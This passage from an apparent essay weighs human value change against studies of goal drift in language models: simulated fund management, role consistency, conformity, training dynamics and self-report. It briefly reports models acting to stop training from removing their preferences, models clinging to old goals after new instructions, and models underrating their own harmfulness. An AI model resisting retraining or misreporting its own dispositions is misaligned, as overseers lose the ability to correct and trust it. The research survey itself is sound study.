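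A defender of goal preservation can answer that the student already has the final goal of coming to love whatever is worth loving. She may have that goal, but it gives her no fixed standard for judging the result, since she expects to learn from the music what to look for. If many human goals are like this, people can be rational and still have little interest in keeping their present values exactly as they are.

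Richard Pettigrew accepts more of the standard method than Paul or Callard does. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group that has to make a joint decision. She gives each self a weight, takes a weighted average of how much they value each outcome, and then calculates expected value as usual. Here is a simplified version with invented scores out of 10, ignoring uncertainty:

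| | Has a child | Stays childless | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at 25 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Anna at 32 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Anna at 45 | 9 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With weights A, having a child scores 5.1 and staying childless scores 6.4, so Anna should stay childless. With weights B, having a child scores 6.8 and staying childless scores 6.2, so she should have the child. At 45, Anna could be one of two people, a mother who would give her life a 9 or a childless woman who would give hers a 6.

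Pettigrew doesn't think rationality dictates a single set of weights. A person might, for example, give more weight to the selves she is more strongly connected to, in Parfit's sense. The method also needs a common scale, and it is hard to say whether a mother's 9 means the same as a childless woman's 9.

Omohundro's argument amounts to giving all the weight to the present self, like the realistic agent in the model by Everitt and colleagues. In that case Anna should stay childless, by 6 to 4. The hedonistic agent gives all the weight to the future self and would have the child. People seem to give some weight to both, and Pettigrew offers a way to see this as reasonable. But the more weight Gandhi gives to a future self who enjoys killing, the better the pill looks to him. People presumably don't want to give weight to every self they might become.

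### Why people do so little guarding

Human behavior fits the goal-preservation argument only loosely. People who care intensely about a value and worry about losing it often take precautions. Religious communities are probably the best example, since many believers worship together every week, prefer to marry within the faith and teach their children to do the same. These habits have other purposes too, but they are much more elaborate than anything most people do to protect their politics or their generosity.

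The mismatch arises partly because people have only weak ways to preserve their values. A pledge or a circle of friends protects values less reliably than a backup copy would. But people also neglect the easy precautions they do have, and the more likely reason for this is that they don't expect to need them. Most of Savoie's lapsed altruists had been sure they would stay committed, and the students Molouki and colleagues followed rarely predicted that their values would weaken.

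Uncertainty about one's own values, which Bostrom emphasises, seems a less important motive. It would give Anna a good reason not to lock in her goals, but people who don't protect their values don't seem to doubt them much. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, that people find it hard to imagine changing partly because they already think their values are admirable.

People do want to grow, but much of that wish is compatible with goal preservation. A man who hopes to be more patient and generous at 50 already admires those traits. Callard's music student is harder to reconcile with goal preservation, because she wants her standards to change in ways she can't yet judge. The wish to become a parent may involve both kinds of change.

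Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking people whether they would take a different imaginary pill, a free one that fixed their deepest values for life. If only a lack of effective means kept people from protecting their values, most should say yes. People who doubted their values or hoped to grow should say no, and those who expected to stay the same anyway might not see the point. The answers would be more informative if the researchers first showed people how much others like them had changed.

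## Whether AI systems keep their goals as people do

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers then train them to behave as assistants. Researchers can run experiments on these models that nobody could run on Anna. They can give a hundred copies of a model the same goal, put each under a different kind of pressure, and then start again from the same point.

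Such a model can have a goal in two senses. An assigned goal is one that someone gives it in words at the start of a task, such as maximising a fund's profits. A trained disposition, such as a tendency to be helpful or to avoid taking sides on immigration, is a learned goal or something close to one, and it persists across tasks. The model pursues an assigned goal only because training has disposed it to follow instructions. No part of the program ranks outcomes by that goal, so it is not a written goal like the malaria planner's.

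### Holding an assigned goal

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four models managed a simulated investment fund. Each had to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation made these goals incompatible. Every quarter the model bought and sold shares, while stakeholder emails and news stories pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch. The researchers scored drift by comparing its trades with those it made without this pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into shares suited to its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, had a drift score of 0.2.

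When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profits. Nearly all the drift disappeared when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal.

Some of this drift may have been superficial. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Developers train models to have these qualities, so a model may have dropped its assigned goal because it kept a trained disposition. Dennis's paper clip machine similarly changes product because its goal is to serve humanity.

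In a harder test, the models pursued profits until the fund reached a certain size, then had to go back to cutting emissions. All four did worse the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). In the hardest runs, however, it kept a few shares that it should have sold.

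Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted because the instruction was now far back in the text. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance was not the main cause. The models seem to have been continuing the pattern of their earlier trades. People may do something similar when they infer their values from their past behaviour.

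*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift more generally as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent whose job is to check other agents' answers might start rejecting good ones. The teenager who became loyal to his gang changed in a similar way, but his loyalty lasted, while the agent starts its next task afresh.

Newer models keep to their goals much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with several models from 2025, and all of them kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 quarters. But when given a fund that the older GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to move it away. In the hardest version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters.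 Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but didn't sell the old ones.

Menon and colleagues also found that some models persisted too much with an earlier goal. After the models had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before it acts switched to the new goal.

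The improvement since 2024 counts slightly against the idea that more intelligent agents change their goals more readily. But the newer models may just have had more training in following instructions. The simulations also don't test the persistence claim directly, because nothing in them altered the underlying model.

### Stated values from one conversation to the next

*Stick to your role!* tested 21 older models on Schwartz's portraits. Each model played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 real people, chatted about an unrelated topic such as chess or grammar, and then answered the questionnaire in that role. If a model kept its roles distinct, Gandalf should value benevolence more than a villain does, whatever the topic of the chat. The highest rank-order correlation between topics was 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Both were lower than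 the comparable correlations for humans over time, which were 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

When the chat grew from 3 messages to 43, the correlation for the most stable model fell from 0.42 to about 0.15, because its characters became more alike. But a typical character still ranked the ten values in much the same order. When the model had no character to play, its rankings after two different topics had a correlation of 0.84. As the model kept to its roles less, it was probably returning to values it had acquired in training.

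Arguments and reading can also shift a model's positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and questions about safety. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side. The models' choices in practical tasks changed too, though not always by the same amount.

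Some of this could be noise. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), when researchers asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times in exactly the same way, the models gave inconsistent answers to more than half the questions in one subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet. But in the study by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after doing its own research and 13.5% after reading in depth, so noise probably explains little of the 13.5%.

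A model that argues its way to a new view in one conversation will normally start the next with its old one, unless a memory feature carries the discussion over. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents a more lasting way to change. The agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, had personalities ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, and lived in a simulated world with little water. Each could rewrite a file describing its values and moral limits once it had gathered enough important memories. In runs of 40 steps, between one and five of the 25 did so, depending on how many memories they needed. Many agents died before they could reflect, so this doesn't show that the rest were content with their values.

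### Settling early in training

Developers usually train an assistant first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout this training and asked each copy 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to find out when values appear. In one small Llama model, fine-tuning on real users' chats made neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely, and their likelihood neared its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Preference training on a standard dataset then changed most positions much less, although one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely.

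This looks like what happened to the Bennington women, but the models could still change. In the standard dataset, the better and worse answers expressed nearly the same values, so training on them did little to shift the models' positions. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed in their values, preference training did reshape those positions. At least in this case, the models' positions had settled because the training data put little pressure on them to change.

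Liu, Xu and colleagues found more resistance to retraining in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They trained models on survey answers typical of American Democrats or Republicans, then tried to remove the resulting preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mix of answers removed it, however strong it was. The same mix had little effect with a form of preference training, and with some longer sequences of methods, no mix removed certain preferences.

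A model's first preference also left traces after later training reversed it. Liu and colleagues took models that had gone through three stages of training and fine-tuned them towards the opposite of their current views. Models that had already changed from one party to the other switched sides on 62% to 83% of the questions, going back to what they had learned first, compared with 25% to 28% for models that had kept their first preference. Simi and colleagues found that old reactions returned in a similar way among the former white supremacists they interviewed.

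Later training can also shift dispositions that seem unrelated to it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice made two models do worse on a measure of self-interest, and that the effect grew with the share of harmful advice. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect.

Arike and colleagues point out that some models have acted to prevent training from removing their existing preferences, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect.

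### Going along with the group

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's experiment for six leading models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill the gap in a sentence, to learn which words it preferred. Then they gave it multiple-choice questions and told it that up to ten other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often.

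In a group with ten others, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they already used it, and 30 points more often if it was a new word with nearly the same meaning. If the word would have changed the meaning of the sentence, the group had no effect on average. Asch's students, by contrast, often followed the group even when its answer was plainly wrong.

Some other models do adopt a group's clear errors. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 openly available models on questions with one right answer. The models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the figure rose to 17.4% when the group's members appeared to be fellow AI systems rather than humans, and fell to 4.2% when they belonged to a rival group that differed only in the colour of its name.

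Unlike Asch's students, the models didn't conform less when one other participant gave the correct answer. A correct answer from a member of the majority's group made no difference, and one from a member of a rival group made the models follow a wrong majority from their own group more often, 21.4% of the time.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the effect in such tests would appear even if the answer were not attributed to anyone, so these models may be leaning towards whatever is in the text rather than responding to other speakers. Either way, the influence is not internalisation in Kelman's terms, because it ends when the researchers delete the other answers.

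### Noticing a change

People often don't notice when someone misrepresents their preferences. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as though they had picked it. The participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some explained in detail why the rejected answer was better. Wu also told fifteen models that they had made the opposite choice to their actual one. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time.

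The models had an advantage, because their original choice and their reasons for it were still in the text of the conversation. When the text included the choice but not the reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false accounts, up from 1.5%, although six models still caught nearly all of them. Even models that could tell what they had chosen often didn't stick to it. When Wu described their choices correctly but pressed them to change, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

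Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how they would behave, for instance how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, and it rose only to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Predictions about AI agents in general did just as well (0.28). Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

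A dramatic change of character seems easier for models to report. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on the right answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the models' worst responses rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell to 0.43. Their ratings of their own harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.62, then fell to 0.14. The ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, but by the end the models rated themselves almost as harmless as at the start, while their behaviour was less than halfway back to its original level. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, though the gap is large.

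In these experiments, researchers did not ask any model how further training would change it, which would be the closest equivalent to asking people how much their values will change in the next ten years.

### How far the human record should move an estimate

Present models resemble people in some of these ways and not in others, so anyone trying to predict future machines still has to decide how much weight to give to human lives. Bayes's rule is the standard way to do this:

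odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the persistence claim is true of machines that learn their goals and keep learning. (Someone convinced by the timing problem might start lower.) Suppose also that the human record is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds in favor of the claim then change from 1:1 to 1:1.5, and its probability falls from 50% to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%.

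These numbers are only illustrative, but there are reasons to expect a modest ratio. Defenders of the persistence claim already expect goals to drift in agents that can't foresee or control the change, and people often can't. Those who reject the claim have to explain why most adults change so little after 30.

The ratio should also depend on the kind of machine, given how differently the causes of human change would affect each one. With the same even odds at the start, and ratios that are again invented:

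| Machine | How many times likelier the human record is if the claim is false | Probability of persistence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a human brain | 3 | 25% |
| Network that keeps learning | 1.5 | 40% |
| Planner with a written goal | 1.05 | 49% |

The ratio may be near 1 for the planner, because people's lives would look much the same whether or not such planners kept their goals.

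### Why billions of people count as few samples

Billions of human lives move the estimate by only ten percentage points because the question is how often minds of different designs keep their goals, and all humans have the same basic brain design. If each person were a separate test with a ratio of 1.5, ten people would multiply the odds against persistence by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probability of persistence would fall below 2%.

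Statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble each other:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people, and ρ is the share of the variation among all possible minds that comes from differences in design. If ρ is 0.5, ten people count as about 1.8 independent cases and eight billion count as 2. If ρ is 0.8, eight billion count as only 1.25. Nobody knows the true value of ρ. Unless it is very small, surveying more people will give a more precise estimate of how often humans change but hardly any more information about other designs.

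Ng and colleagues used the same 25 characters in all nine runs of their main experiment in a simulated world. They therefore treat the resulting 225 life histories as repeated observations of those 25 characters.

Language models are designed differently from people, but they aren't independent of them. They learn from human writing, so a model that follows the majority may have learned to do so from people. They also learn from each other. Liu and colleagues took models with a particular leaning, collected their answers to questions in mathematics and general knowledge, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models acquired the same leaning, although none of the questions asked for an opinion. Twelve models that behave alike may therefore count as far fewer than twelve independent cases.

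Better evidence about why people's values change could move the ratio in either direction. It would move towards 1 if most people would take a free pill that fixed their values for life, or if most lasting change turned out to come from hormones and ageing, because human drift would then be a poor guide to machines that can copy their goals and don't age. If more capable people turned out to change their final goals more than others do, even after correcting for noise, and to do so by thinking, that might justify a ratio of 3 for a network that keeps learning.

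Experiments would be more informative than either finding if they used networks that differed in architecture and training data, kept learning for months, and had some way to protect their goals. If several of these networks predicted a change in their goals and let it happen, that would be strong evidence against the persistence claim for learned goals. If they learned a great deal but kept their original goals, human drift would look more like a peculiarity of human brains.
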